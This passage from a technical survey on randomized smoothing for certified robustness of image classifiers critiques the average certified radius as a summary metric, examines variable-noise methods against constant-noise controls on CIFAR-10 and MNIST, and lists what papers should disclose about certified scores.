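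### Why the average certified radius is a poor summary

Many papers summarize a certified-accuracy curve by its average certified radius, which is the average over all test images, counting wrong predictions as zero. It equals the area under the curve. In the example with ten images, the average is 0.40 for σ = 0.25 and 0.50 for σ = 1.0. A reader who sees only these averages would prefer the higher noise level and miss that it certifies two fewer images at radius 0.25.

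Sun and colleagues list new evaluation metrics as one way researchers have tried to improve work on randomized smoothing. The average certified radius has at least three weaknesses that justify looking for alternatives.

A useless classifier can have a high average certified radius. A classifier that labels every image "cat" is right on 10 percent of the CIFAR-10 test set, and with 100,000 noisy copies of each image, its certified radius is always 3.81σ. With σ = 2.5, its average certified radius is 0.1 × 3.81 × 2.5, or 0.95. The highest average that Chen and colleagues report on CIFAR-10 is 0.80. Raising σ increases the "cat" classifier's average without limit, while its accuracy stays at 10 percent.

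The average certified radius also depends mainly on easy images. Raising an image's vote share from 50 to 60 percent adds 0.25σ to its radius, while raising it from 99 to 99.9 percent adds 0.76σ. A developer can therefore raise the average more by making the network slightly more consistent on images it already handles well than by correcting mistakes.

Chen and colleagues' comparison shows how few images can decide the result. With 26,000 copies, no image can have a radius above 3.46 at σ = 1.0, so the uniform reduction certifies no images at 3.5. Their method still certifies 67 of the 500 images at that radius. If the votes on these 67 images are unanimous, each one's radius grows by about 0.3, which adds 0.04 to the average over all 500 and accounts for almost the entire difference between 0.917 and 0.958.

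Finally, the average certified radius can change considerably even when the network stays the same. Raising the maximum number of copies from 100,000 to 500,000 increased Chen and colleagues' average on ImageNet from 0.958 to 1.015, while certified accuracy at radii 0 and 2.0 did not change. The type of bound can matter even more. The standard procedure estimates only the leading class's share and assumes that the runner-up could have all the other votes, so it can certify a prediction only if the leading class has a majority. If the certifier instead divides α between two bounds, one for each class, shares of 40 and 20 percent can give a radius of 0.29σ. Voráček found that this raised the average from 0.50 to 0.61 on one CIFAR-10 network at σ = 1.0.

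The average is useful for comparing two sampling procedures on the same smoothed classifier, as long as the full curve appears next to it. When classifiers come from different papers, the average mixes the effects of the network, noise level, sample size and bound.

### Comparing variable noise with a higher constant level

A method that varies σ may do well only because it uses more noise on average. For example, at a base level of 0.12, the extra noise in Súkeník and colleagues' slowly changing rule raises the typical maximum certified radius from 0.46 to 0.48. At a radius of 0.47, constant noise at the base level gives zero certified accuracy however good the network is, so almost any method with slightly more noise would look better there.

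To test for this effect, Súkeník and colleagues compared the variable-noise rule with a control whose constant noise equaled the rule's average. On CIFAR-10, the control used noise levels of 0.126, 0.263 and 0.53 instead of 0.12, 0.25 and 0.50. They trained the networks for both with the same higher noise, so that neither had an advantage in training.

The rule's advantage in certified accuracy disappeared against this control, even at a base level of 0.12, where it had looked strongest. The results for accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images, averaged over eight runs, are similar:

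| Method | Base level 0.12 | Base level 0.25 | Base level 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant noise at the base level | 85.1% | 79.2% | 67.4% |
| Variable noise | 85.2% | 78.0% | 67.3% |
| Constant noise at the variable rule's average | 85.3% | 78.0% | 67.3% |

The variable rule and the control differ by at most 0.1 points. At a base level of 0.25, both are 1.2 points below the original constant noise, which suggests that any loss comes from the higher noise, not from varying it. The variable rule gave slightly more even accuracy across classes than the control at the two higher levels on CIFAR-10, but not on MNIST.

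Results in the same experiments also varied between training runs. Súkeník and colleagues trained nine networks with identical settings at each noise level. The standard deviation of the networks' accuracy on unperturbed images was 0.6 points at a base σ of 0.12, 0.4 at 0.25 and 1.9 at 0.50. Certifying the same network several times gave almost the same results. A one-point improvement at σ = 0.50 from a single training run is therefore weak evidence for a new method, even if the test set is large. Súkeník and colleagues estimate that measuring average accuracy at this level to within 0.1 points would take roughly 400 training runs. Their own certified-accuracy curves for the control come from one training run each, so they could have missed a small advantage for the variable rule.

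If a rule barely changes σ, comparing it with constant noise at its average σ is enough. A method that chooses between levels as far apart as 0.25 and 1.0 needs to be compared with several constant levels, because its average may be a poor choice at every radius. For example, constant noise of 0.5 was the stronger baseline for Dual Randomized Smoothing at most radii.

### What a paper should disclose

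A paper that reports certified scores should state:

- when the developers fixed the model and the certification rule, and which test inputs and labels they had by then
- how they chose the noise level, and whether every point on a curve comes from the same classifier
- what the deployed system computes when it receives a perturbed input, and why the certificate covers it
- which confidence bound they used, and its failure probability after all selection and early stopping
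- the average and largest number of network runs per input, including pilot samples and searches
- the full certified-accuracy curve, with the number of test inputs and training runs behind it
- for variable noise, the results of constant noise at several levels, including the method's own average, with equivalent training
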